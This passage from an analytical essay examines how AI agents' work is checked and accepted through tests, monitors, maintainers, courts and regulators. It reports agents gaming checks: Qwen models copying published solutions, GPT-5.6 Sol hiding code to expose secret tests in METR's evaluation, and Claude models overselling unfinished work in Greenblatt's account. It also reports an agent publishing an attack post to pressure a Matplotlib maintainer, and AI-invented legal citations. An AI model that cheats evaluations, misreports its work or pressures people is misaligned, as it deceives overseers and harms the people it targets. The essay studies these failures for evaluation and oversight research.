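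The cleanest way to ensure that a model hasn't already seen the outcomes is to test it only on events after its training cutoff, but evaluators then have to wait for those outcomes. Nobody can fully check a model's twelve-month forecasts until at least a year after its cutoff, and by then the developer has probably replaced it. Short forecasts are quicker to check, but a model that predicts next month's sales well may not do as well on next year's.

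Even an accurate revenue forecast doesn't show whether a price was the right one, because the company never sees revenue at the price it rejected. Forecasting the results of randomised experiments avoids this problem. Persson and colleagues cite a study in which models' forecasts of social-science experiments correlated strongly with the real effects, including for some experiments published after the models' training cutoff. Hut and Masoero's results suggest the correlation may not hold for the small differences that companies usually test.

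### Decisions that happen only once

Some decisions can't be randomised. A company can't enter Brazil for only half of its customers or merge with a competitor only in randomly chosen weeks. Prices can't be randomised either if the law or the risk of a public outcry requires one price for everyone. In a marketplace, even a randomised test can mislead, because a discount for one group of buyers may use up the stock that the other group wanted.

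Companies can sometimes randomise part of a decision. A chain that plans to open in 20 cities could choose the order at random and compare the early cities with those that don't have a shop yet. This would show how shops perform in their first months, but not how a competitor would respond to a national launch.

When only one place gets the change, comparisons with similar places provide weaker evidence. Suppose a company raises its price in one country and keeps it the same in 19 others. If the company picked the country at random and the change had no effect, that country would still have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest rise in revenue. So even the largest rise would only just reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Companies also tend to pick the country where they expect a price rise to succeed, which makes the comparison less fair.

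For the largest decisions, the evidence left is mostly the record of similar cases and of the adviser's earlier forecasts. If an agent gives each of 40 market entries a 70% chance of success, about 28 should succeed, and a result of 15 would show that the agent was overconfident. This record covers only the markets the company entered. If a competitor enters a market the company rejected, its result is only partial evidence of whether the rejection was right, because the competitor has different costs and may be selling a different product.

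## Acceptance by maintainers, courts and regulators

Maintainers, judges and regulators often care where work comes from. They may refuse good work because nobody will take responsibility for it or because their rules don't allow it, and testing the work itself won't show whether they will refuse it. Customers, by contrast, rarely know or care whether an agent set the price they pay.

### Project rules on AI contributions

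Most popular open-source projects still seem to have no written rules about AI. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora (2026) searched 1,000 popular repositories and found 118 policies. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a person in the loop and 51% required disclosure. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found similar attitudes, with 83.3% of policies permitting or encouraging AI use in code and 14.9% forbidding it. It also found that 43.4% of policies hold the human contributor accountable for the result.

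The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has one of the clearest policies on AI-generated code. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each patch to certify that they have the right to submit it under the kernel's licence. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only people can legally certify this. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An assistant that finds a bug must also write a fix, try to reproduce the bug, and leave the submission to a person. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the policy came out of a 2025 meeting where kernel maintainers agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable.

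When code fails, a signature gives maintainers someone to question and a reason to be wary of that person's next patch. It doesn't show that the code works, or even that the signer read it.

Developers have found it harder to agree on whether contributors should disclose AI use. In September 2026, the Linux kernel documentation still had a section asking contributors to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag, but the current version does not. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, had already proposed that the tag stop naming particular models, which he considered free advertising, and a colleague noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags altogether. In *Documentation*, a mailing-list thread about dropping the requirement, one developer called the resulting data flawed and its purpose unclear. The senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that maintainers wanted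 to know when contributors had used a language model. The Python Developer's Guide's *Guidelines for using AI tools* makes submitters responsible for their work whether or not they used AI, and leaves disclosure optional.

Some projects also require contributors to sign a legal agreement about ownership of the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected agent pull requests and found that some failed because they did not meet such legal requirements, a problem that a better patch would not have solved.

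### Curl's bug bounty

Curl is a data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations. In April 2019, the project began paying people who reported security holes. It confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000 in total. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, writes that the share of reports that were real fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. Somebody had to investigate every report, and some of the false ones took a long time to disprove. The project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026.

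Stenberg had tried milder measures first. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux, he added a form asking whether reporters had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Public shaming worked a little, but bans didn't work well because anyone could open a new account the next day.

The reports then improved. In March, curl returned to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had left, but without offering rewards. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes reports arriving about twice as often as in 2025. Of these, 15–16% were real vulnerabilities, up from less than 5% in 2025, and nearly all showed signs of AI use.

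Ending the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, and AI tools were improving at the same time. Ruby, Node and Rails had also paid bounties without a similar flood of reports.

Better reports still left the maintainers with a lot of work, because each real vulnerability needs a patch and a public advisory. In *The pressure* (May 2026), Stenberg says that curl was getting more than one report a day and that he spent almost all his working time on them. His wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and he was considering working less.

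An overloaded reviewer can make an agent look better than it is. In the earlier example, where one in ten candidates is good and the evaluator is right 90% of the time, the evaluator accepts 18% of the agent's work. If fatigue raises the false-accept rate from 10% to 20%, the evaluator accepts 27% even though the agent hasn't improved, and the good share of the accepted work falls from a half to a third. Stenberg doesn't report that this has happened at curl. Tired reviewers could also become stricter, or stop reading.

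### Pressure on maintainers

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request meant to speed up Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. The agent responded with a blog post attacking him and linked to it in a comment, telling him to "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for closing the agent's pull request. Matplotlib requires a person in the loop, to spare its volunteers, and it had set this task aside for new programmers. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than he would have needed to fix it himself. He also wanted a person to learn to contribute, which even a perfect patch from an agent could not achieve. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now states that maintainers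 will close AI-generated pull requests for tasks reserved for new programmers, and it bars agents from interacting with the project directly.

Shambaugh closed the change before the maintainers decided that its speed gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having. They would have rejected it anyway, but Shambaugh would also have closed a useful patch from the same agent. The agent's complaint was therefore correct about how the decision was made, if not about the value of its code.

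The attack didn't get the code merged, but Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked to its post instead of his. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's anonymous operator claimed to have given it little guidance and not to have read the post before it appeared. The operator left the agent running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh believes the operator's account, but nobody can confirm it.

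In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that an agent under test had pressured a real maintainer to accept a code change, but the maintainer refused.

The maintainers refused in both cases, so neither shows that an agent can win acceptance this way. But failed attempts are easier to discover, because a successful one would look like an ordinary merge. Pressure has worked before, though as far as anyone knows it came from people rather than agents. In 2022, several accounts complained that the maintainer of xz Utils, a compression tool, was too slow, and he gave a helpful newcomer more control over the project. Two years later, that newcomer's account released versions containing a hidden backdoor. An engineer found it after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. Shambaugh worries that one person with a hundred agents could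 now target thousands of people.

### Invented citations in court

The news site Ars Technica covered the Matplotlib incident in an article that attributed quotations to Shambaugh, who recognised that he had never written them. The site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Courts have a similar problem with filings that cite invented decisions, but the judges said to have written them may never see the filings.

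In an Arizona appeal over Social Security benefits, the judge found that 12 of the 19 cited cases were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported" (Cronkite News, 2025). Three of the 12 did not exist, though they carried case numbers and the initials of real federal judges. The judge sanctioned the lawyer responsible.

A court will usually accept a filing without anyone first looking up its citations. An invented case has the right format and supports the argument, so a reader has no reason to doubt it until they search for it. Looking up a case takes minutes, and a program with access to a legal database could do much of this automatically. Checking whether a real case supports the claim takes longer, because somebody has to read it. Opposing lawyers have a good reason to do both, but perhaps nobody will if the opponent has no lawyer or the parties settle early.

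Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in December 2025. According to the software vendor Vaquill, it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The total therefore grew by an average of about five a day. The American Legal Blogger claimed in June that it was growing by eight a day, which is hard to reconcile with these totals.

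These figures can't show how often courts miss false citations. Courts may be finding more because lawyers and AI users are filing more of them, or because judges now know to look. Someone could estimate the true rate by drawing a random sample of filings and checking every citation, even in cases where nobody complained.

Penalties vary, and some of the decisions that Charlotin lists ended with only a warning. The American Legal Blogger reports that US penalties totaled over $145,000 in the first quarter of 2026 and that 496 of 1,598 cases worldwide involved licensed lawyers, but it is a weak source for both figures. If about two thirds of new cases were in the US, as in the database overall, the average US penalty that quarter was probably under $500. Lawyers may have more to fear from losing clients or facing professional discipline than from these penalties.

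Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Specialist software hasn't solved it either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. It also cites a change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Like the kernel's sign-off, the rule makes a named person responsible for checking the work before anyone else spends time on it.

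### A permit for driverless taxis

In California, a company needs permission from two agencies before its driverless taxis can carry paying customers. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers. This process can take a long time, as it did for Waymo.

| Permission | Main evidence or conditions | When Waymo received it |
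|---|---|---|
| DMV: test with a safety driver | Trained drivers and $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover | 2014 |
| DMV: test without a driver | A communication link to the car and a plan for dealing with police and emergency services | October 2018 |
| DMV: deploy the cars to the public | Test results, limits on where and when the car can drive, and a crash data recorder | September 2021, at first with a safety driver |
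| Commission: carry passengers without a driver, free of charge | A DMV driverless permit and a passenger safety plan | November 2022 |
| Commission: charge for driverless rides | A DMV deployment permit, a passenger safety plan and regular data reports | August 2023 |

The table leaves out the commission's separate permits for taxi services with a safety driver. Waymo applied for the final permission in December 2022 and received it about eight months later, nearly five years after it received permission to test without a driver.

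The DMV depends heavily on what companies certify and report about their own cars. In April 2025, it proposed that ordinary-sized cars complete at least 50,000 miles of testing before moving to the next stage. That is far too few miles to establish safety by counting crashes. If human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, a car ten times as dangerous would have a 61% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The test might expose a car that constantly blocks traffic or brakes for no reason, but regulators need other evidence about serious accidents.

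Regulators can also withdraw permission. In August 2023, the commission let Cruise, owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise denied withholding video of the dragging.

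The DMV's decision therefore depended on the car's driving and on the company's honesty, which a crash test can't measure. The commission's approval two months earlier had not settled the matter, because regulators can withdraw a permit when new evidence emerges.

Other people can challenge a permit too. San Francisco's city government, which had complained about driverless cars obstructing fire engines, asked the commission to reconsider its August decision. A company that loses a permit can ask for a hearing. Appeals let evaluators correct both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. An agent facing a faulty test program has no way to appeal unless a person intervenes.

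### Safety standards for robots

Industrial robots usually go through a different acceptance process. ISO 10218, an international standard revised in 2025, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation, including its tools, fences and sensors. The supplier has to identify the ways the machine could injure someone, reduce those risks, and document tests of protective functions such as emergency stops. Robots that work close to people must also stay within limits on how hard they can hit or press against a person.

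ISO publishes the standard but doesn't certify robots. In the European Union, most machine makers can assess their own products and declare that they comply with the law. A new machinery regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions depend on self-evolving machine learning.

None of this evidence shows whether the robot does its task well. A robot that drops half the parts it picks up can still meet the standard if it stops reliably when someone enters its workspace. This makes learned policies easier to approve, because a separate safety controller can limit the robot's speed and force regardless of the policy's output.

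A robot that clears a kitchen table falls under ISO 13482, which covers service robots in places such as homes, and not under ISO 10218. Compliance could reassure a family that the arm won't injure a child, but they would still have to find out for themselves whether the robot breaks glasses.

### Rejecting good work because a machine made it

Rules about who may submit work can exclude good work, and maintainers don't always say why they reject a contribution. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. Some maintainers objected to AI on principle or said only that the work looked AI-generated. Maintainers closed most of the pull requests without comment or review.

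Maintainers rarely give distrust as a reason for rejecting AI-written changes. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that it accounted for 1.8% of rejections of AI-written security changes. The true share could be higher, since many maintainers left no reason. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports signs that maintainers may reject agents' work faster, but this could be because its faults are easier to see, not because maintainers distrust it.

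A maintainer can have a good reason to reject work without reading it. Suppose a good patch saves the project three hours and any patch takes an hour to review. If 10 out of 100 agent patches are good, reviewing them all takes 100 hours and saves 30, so the project is better off banning agent patches, even though it loses ten good ones. Reviewing is worthwhile only if more than a third are good.

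Projects can set rules for newcomers that don't depend on whether they use AI. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, a discussion among developers of scientific software, a contributor named Jake suggested barring newcomers from submitting AI-written code. Another participant replied that the problem was low-effort work, which long-standing contributors could also submit, with or without AI. Maintainers could instead limit how many patches a newcomer has open at once and raise the limit as their work proves sound. A careful person using an agent could then build a reputation, but so could an attacker willing to behave well for two years, as the account behind the xz Utils backdoor did.

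A project may often need to revisit whatever dividing line it chooses. At curl, a ban on AI-assisted security reports would have looked sensible in 2025, but by April 2026 it would have blocked nearly every report of a real vulnerability.

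## Training agents on imperfect checks

Maintainers, courts and regulators judge finished work, usually one piece at a time. Reinforcement learning needs many thousands of judgments, so developers train agents with evaluators that are easier to run but capture only part of what people want. Researchers can study the effect by training an agent with one of these evaluators and then testing it with a measure closer to the real goal.

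In *The Verification Horizon*, Binghai Wang, Chenlong Zhang and colleagues (2026) report several such experiments on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models. They judge a reward by three criteria. Scalability is whether developers can produce it cheaply in the quantities that training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intention it reflects. Robustness is whether it stays accurate on unusual work and while a model is optimising against it.

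Most evaluators meet only two of the three criteria of faithfulness, robustness and scalability. Tests scale well and are fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges also scale well and can consider more of what the user wants, but a strong model can learn to game them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them. For the pricing change, a year's revenue fails on scalability, and first-week subscriptions fail on robustness.

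### Tests as a reward

The Qwen team built training tasks from GitHub pull requests. For each task, a program restores the project to its state before a human's fix, the agent tries to solve the problem, and the tests that came with the fix determine the reward. The tests have to fail on the old code and pass on the human's version.

That requirement doesn't guarantee that the tests check what the task description asks for. Some descriptions referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests passed only if the solution reproduced a typing error from the original code. The team had an agent inspect each task and filter out those with unclear descriptions or mismatched tests. These faulty tasks were much more common among the tasks the model never solved, so some of the apparent difficulty came from the evaluator. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two SWE-bench variants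 and made little difference on a third.

Good tests don't stop an agent from copying the answer. The team had removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it, but agents still retrieved published solutions in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% of all attempts.

The next step was to add a monitor that records the agent's commands, network access and edits, and lowers the reward when they match a known way of cheating. Between rounds of training, a reviewing agent looks for new ways of cheating and adds them to the monitor's list.

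| Average over three SWE-bench variants | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no cheating detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, cheating detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Someone who saw only the total would pick the model trained without the monitor. Late in that model's training, the share of clean solutions fell sharply with no such decline in the test results, an example of Goodhart's law within a single training run.

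The fall from 28.57% to 0.56% may overstate the drop in cheating, because the same monitor both penalised and counted it. A model that learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses would get the same figures. About a third of the monitored model's apparently clean solutions would have to be undetected cheats to cancel its 20-point gain, which seems unlikely but possible. The gain also does not necessarily mean that the model became better at programming, since the unmonitored model may have copied answers to problems it could have solved without cheating. Testing both models with every known source of answers removed would help settle both questions.

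### Rubrics and the length of a web page

Tests can't measure whether a website looks good, so the Qwen team gave a model judge a rubric for each web-design task, with an average of about 26 items covering function, content, appearance and ease of use. The judge's ranking of eight models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 or 0.905, depending on which model was the judge. But the judge agreed with humans on only 34–41% of 15,698 individual comparisons. If ties count as a separate outcome, random guessing would agree about a third of the time.

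A ranking averages over hundreds of tasks, so random errors mostly cancel out. Reinforcement learning rewards individual attempts, but it can also tolerate random errors over many attempts. A consistent error, however, trains the model toward the wrong behavior. In one case, judges that looked only at code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the model learned to write increasingly long code.

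To fix this, the team had the judge score recordings of the page in use. One model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, and a program carries them out in a real browser. Training with this reward gave higher test scores, and the code stopped getting longer. The judge still reads the source code, so a model might find another way to inflate its score.

The team generated four pages for each task, kept the ones the interactive judge preferred, and trained a model on them. The model's score in a human evaluation, the closest measure of the goal, rose from 78 to 84. The team didn't report a comparison with training on randomly chosen pages, so the judge's selection may not account for the whole gain.

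### Learning from users' replies

People who work with a coding assistant constantly give it implicit feedback by telling it to undo a change, rephrasing a request, or moving on to the next job. The Qwen team collected 125,528 records of senior engineers at the company working with an assistant and had a model label each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral. The model had to quote the engineer's words as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

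The simplest way to use such records is to train a model to imitate everything the assistant did. The team's preferred method also uses the labels. For each labelled stretch of work S, it calculates

r(S) = Σ [log π(y) − log π₀(y)]

where y runs over the tokens (word fragments) in that stretch, π is the probability that the model in training gives each one, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. Training pushes r above a running average for work that engineers approved of and below it for work they rejected. The model goes on imitating the neutral stretches.

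This method scored 28.1% on an internal benchmark of software tasks, compared with 14.8% for plain imitation of the same records. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for imitation. Ignoring the rejected work gave a lower average score over three benchmarks than imitating it (37.2% against 41.8%), perhaps because an unsatisfactory answer still contains many sensible steps.

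These results are good evidence that feedback from everyday work can improve performance on unrelated tasks. But the reward depended on a model's reading of the engineers' replies, and the benchmarks didn't measure whether engineers accepted more of the new model's work. An engineer's next message also arrives too soon to reflect a fault that appears six months later.

### An agent that checks whole programs

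When the task is to build an entire program from a description, writing adequate tests is a large job. The Qwen team instead had an agent turn the description into a checklist, try out the program and score it. They tested this evaluator by having it pick the best of up to four attempts at each of 104 tasks that already had test suites.

Early versions tested single functions without checking whether the whole program ran, and sometimes repaired the code before grading it or excused its failures. Better instructions raised the share of correct picks from 57.9% to 67.4%, but an even longer list of rules lowered it to 59.6%.

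Selecting training examples by the evaluator's scores helped little. A model trained on 9,139 highly rated examples scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 after training on the same number of random examples and 11.4 before any training. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on any examples at all, and training on all 19,050 gave 24.8. The two-point advantage of selection is also smaller than the fluctuations within one run, as the model trained on the full set scored 23.1, 21.2 and then 24.8 at successive checkpoints.

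### Whether a fixed reward can last

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward function can remain effective as a model improves, so developers have to keep improving their evaluators. A reward can stop being useful because every attempt gets the same score, or because the model has learned to exploit the gap between the reward and the goal. The copied solutions and the overlong web pages are examples of exploitation.

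The main experiment doesn't establish the general claim because it only compares a regularly updated monitor with no monitor. To show whether the updates matter, the team would need a third run in which the monitor kept its original list of tricks throughout. If cheating stayed rare in that run, a fixed list would have been enough, at least for that model.

Formal mathematics is a counterexample to the claim in its strongest form. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes proof assistants such as Lean as sound, deterministic verifiers. Bugs aside, such a program accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so even a more capable model can't get an invalid proof accepted. Developers may run out of theorems that are hard enough, but they can keep the same checker. They still have to state each theorem correctly, because the checker doesn't check whether a formal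 statement means what its author intended.

The Qwen team also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program. But an evaluator can demand a proof, as in the reply to Wentworth's example of programs that stop. The team's conclusion is more convincing as a warning about rewards that an agent can exploit. The warning applies to almost any reward a developer could practically use for the code change, the table or the price.

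### Predicting the result before the work ends

A quick final check doesn't help much if the agent has to work for a long time to reach it. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, predict a coding agent's final test result from an unfinished attempt. A model judge gives the attempt a score on each item of a rubric, such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug or tested its edit, and combines the scores:

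predicted reward = Σ (weight × score) ÷ Σ weights

A prediction used to choose between attempts at the same task has to rank them correctly, but it doesn't have to be an accurate probability.

One use is to direct a search, in which the system starts several attempts, pauses to rank them, and continues the most promising ones. Yao and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing among eight attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

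| How the system chooses | Solved by Nemotron 3 Ultra | Solved by Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| One fixed rubric for all tasks | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| A reward model trained on past attempts | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| A rubric written for each task | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| A rubric based on comparing finished attempts | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Early prediction, ranking every 60 steps | 67.6% | 71.4% |
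| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

The fixed rubric came from people's feedback on real agent sessions, yet it did no better than chance here. Rubrics for individual tasks did slightly better, but they were often too coarse to identify a single best attempt. With the Qwen model, two or more attempts tied for the top score on 88.8% of tasks. Yao and colleagues suspect that the trained reward model transfers poorly to Nemotron because it learned mainly from another Qwen model's attempts. The table gives little support for this, since the reward model beat random choice by about three points with both models.

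Early prediction captured about half of the possible gain over random choice. Part of its advantage comes from lessons from other tasks whose test results were already known. Early prediction also works partly because agents that start with a wrong idea of what caused a bug rarely abandon it, so an attempt that will fail often looks wrong early.

Yao and colleagues also used predicted rewards for training. They stopped each attempt after 40 turns and rewarded a small Qwen model based on its rubric score. The model solved 51.6% of test tasks, up from 44.5% before training. A model trained on complete attempts and real test results solved 49.7%. Training on the shortened attempts used 52.7% fewer tokens, not counting rubric preparation.

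This is surprising because the rubric and the tests ranked pairs of attempts in the same order only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the model often couldn't learn from the tests, because every attempt had the same test result in 34.3% of groups. The rubric judge did not separate the attempts in 9.9% of groups. The advantage could disappear with more training tasks, since each run used 250 and the original version of the competing method used 14,600.

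A more serious limitation for tasks without a quick check is that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote these rubrics after seeing earlier attempts at the same tasks and their test results. In preliminary experiments, training with rubrics that a weaker model wrote without the results worked less well than training on the tests. As with the surrogate index, somebody has to collect the final outcomes first. A pricing agent, for example, could learn which early signs predict a good year only from price changes that had already been in place for a year.

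### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a trained model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

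| How METR scores detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Scoring cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's usual method, treats the model as unable to do any task on which it cheated. Scoring them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Even 11.3 hours could be too high, since any cheating that METR missed counts as success.

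METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, so the model looks either unremarkable or far ahead of all the others, depending on the scoring rule. METR concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and had the right to approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

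METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model cheated much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. The same worry applies to the Qwen model, which the monitor caught cheating in only 1.3% of all attempts, including those that failed the tests.

### Does skill transfer to work without a check?

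Wei's law predicts that AI will improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check. People disagree about how much of that improvement carries over to other work. Pessimists think judgement will lag, because whether someone made a good decision about what to build or which result to doubt becomes clear only from outcomes that are scarce and slow to arrive. Yao and colleagues compared their training methods after 384 steps, which would take about 95 years if each step had to wait 90 days for an outcome.

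In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, mainly on large tasks and ones that a program can't easily check. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a project to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the project using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed, and the model's report presented keeping the old code as a deliberate choice. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it hadn't.

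A second AI could catch much of this, but the first AI's write-ups sometimes misled it, occasionally even when it had been told exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Greenblatt thinks the main cause is that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks rewarded work for looking good to the grader. If so, training neglects models' judgement on these tasks and also teaches them to hide the lack of it.

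His explanation is a guess about training he couldn't observe, and his evidence comes mostly from his use of two models on unusually long and difficult tasks. He says he often can't tell whether a model was misleading him or just wasn't capable enough. He gives a 70% chance that the problem will be greatly reduced within a year on work like his. But he thinks it will very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work.

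Optimists reply that an agent that learns to plan, test its ideas and recover from mistakes on checkable tasks may also do so on tasks that are hard to check. The engineers who planned the first moon landing, for example, had learned their skills on other work. METR's study of maintainers gives this view some support, since acceptance of agents' patches rose over time, though probably more slowly than the agents' test scores.

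Another reply is that people notice bad work eventually. A program that doesn't work annoys its users, and a poor head of marketing leaves a company short of customers. A buyer could therefore wait a year and then decide whether to reward an agent, without having to understand how it did the work.

Delayed rewards can penalise a failure only if it is visible. A website crash is easy to notice, but when a price earns 2% less than the alternative would have, the year's results look normal. Delayed rewards can also favour work whose faults take longer to surface. Greenblatt expects that checking work for longer could train agents to cheat in ways that survive the longer checks.

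A company can avoid the 95-year wait by recording many decisions and training on all the outcomes at once, as the Qwen team did with its engineers' replies. But the recorded outcomes come from an older model's decisions, and a better model would make different ones.

How much the dispute matters depends on which tasks need judgement. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt called AI research and development "pretty verifiable", because agents can repeatedly try changes and keep those that improve a metric. That is truer of the engineering than of choosing what to investigate. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents ran hundreds of experiments successfully but gave up on their best ideas too early.

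A direct test would be to train one model only on tasks with automated checks, saving copies along the way. Experts who didn't know which copy was which could then grade each copy's work on tasks without such checks and follow that work for several months. METR's trend can't replace this experiment because it comes from comparing commercial models, whose developers may also have trained them on human judgements of code quality.

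## Designing agent loops around proxies and delayed feedback

Companies already give agents hard-to-verify work without knowing how well skill at checkable tasks transfers to it. They have to guide the agents with proxies most of the time and make corrections when the true outcomes become known. Researchers have tested some ways of doing this on working agents, mostly at video platforms with huge numbers of users. Other design choices are based on mathematics or practitioners' advice.

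### Picking the best of many attempts

An agent can make many attempts at a task and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose proxy scores and true values are jointly normal with correlation r. An attempt that scores s standard deviations above average then has a true value that is, on average, r × s standard deviations above average. The expected true value of the best of n attempts is therefore

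r × (expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution)

For 100 attempts, the expected maximum is 2.51, so the winner is 1.25 standard deviations better than an average attempt if r is 0.5, and 2.26 better if r is 0.9.

| Attempts | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.9, but 1 attempt in 200 breaks the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| 40 | 1.08 | 1.94 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.26 | 1.37 |
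| 1,000 | 1.62 | 2.92 | 0.02 |

Each extra attempt improves the winner less than the one before. With r at 0.5, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds 0.37 standard deviations to the winner's expected quality, and raising r to 0.65 would add about as much without any new attempts. The winner's score also exaggerates its quality. At r = 0.5, a winner that scores 2.5 standard deviations above average is, on average, only 1.25 above it in quality, so a company should discount its forecast accordingly.

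An experiment on office work supports putting effort into checking an agent's output. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 600 tasks in areas such as sales and finance. With one attempt per task, the agent succeeded 22.3% of the time. Using a model-based evaluator to pick from six attempts raised this to 31.2%, and an improved evaluator added another 4.6 percentage points with the same six attempts.

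In the table's last column, one attempt in 200 exploits a fault in the proxy and gets an enormous score unrelated to its quality. Ten attempts have a 95% chance of including no such exploit, but 1,000 almost certainly include at least one, which is then selected for its score. The expected true value peaks at about 40 attempts and then falls almost to zero, so for a large search the crude proxy with r = 0.5 is much better than the accurate one with a rare fault.

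Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They treat the proxy score as the sum of the true value and an independent error. A very high score is probably due to whichever of the two reaches extremes more often. If the error is heavy-tailed, extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. When the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, attempts with extremely high scores are on average no better than attempts picked at random. When the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, demanding higher scores keeps producing better work.

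Developers often train models with a penalty for straying far from the original model, partly to prevent this kind of failure. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can then stay very close to the original and still get an arbitrarily high average reward by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score, without doing better work than before.

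They also examined two models that score text and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. This is only mildly reassuring for agents, because both models were fairly small and the proofs that optimisation works with light tails assume that error and true value are independent. The researchers think this assumption is probably false in practice.

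Capping the score helps because a cheat then can't score higher than an honest pass. Suppose 5% of attempts pass a test suite honestly and another 0.5% pass by cheating. One in eleven passing attempts is then a cheat, however many attempts the agent makes.

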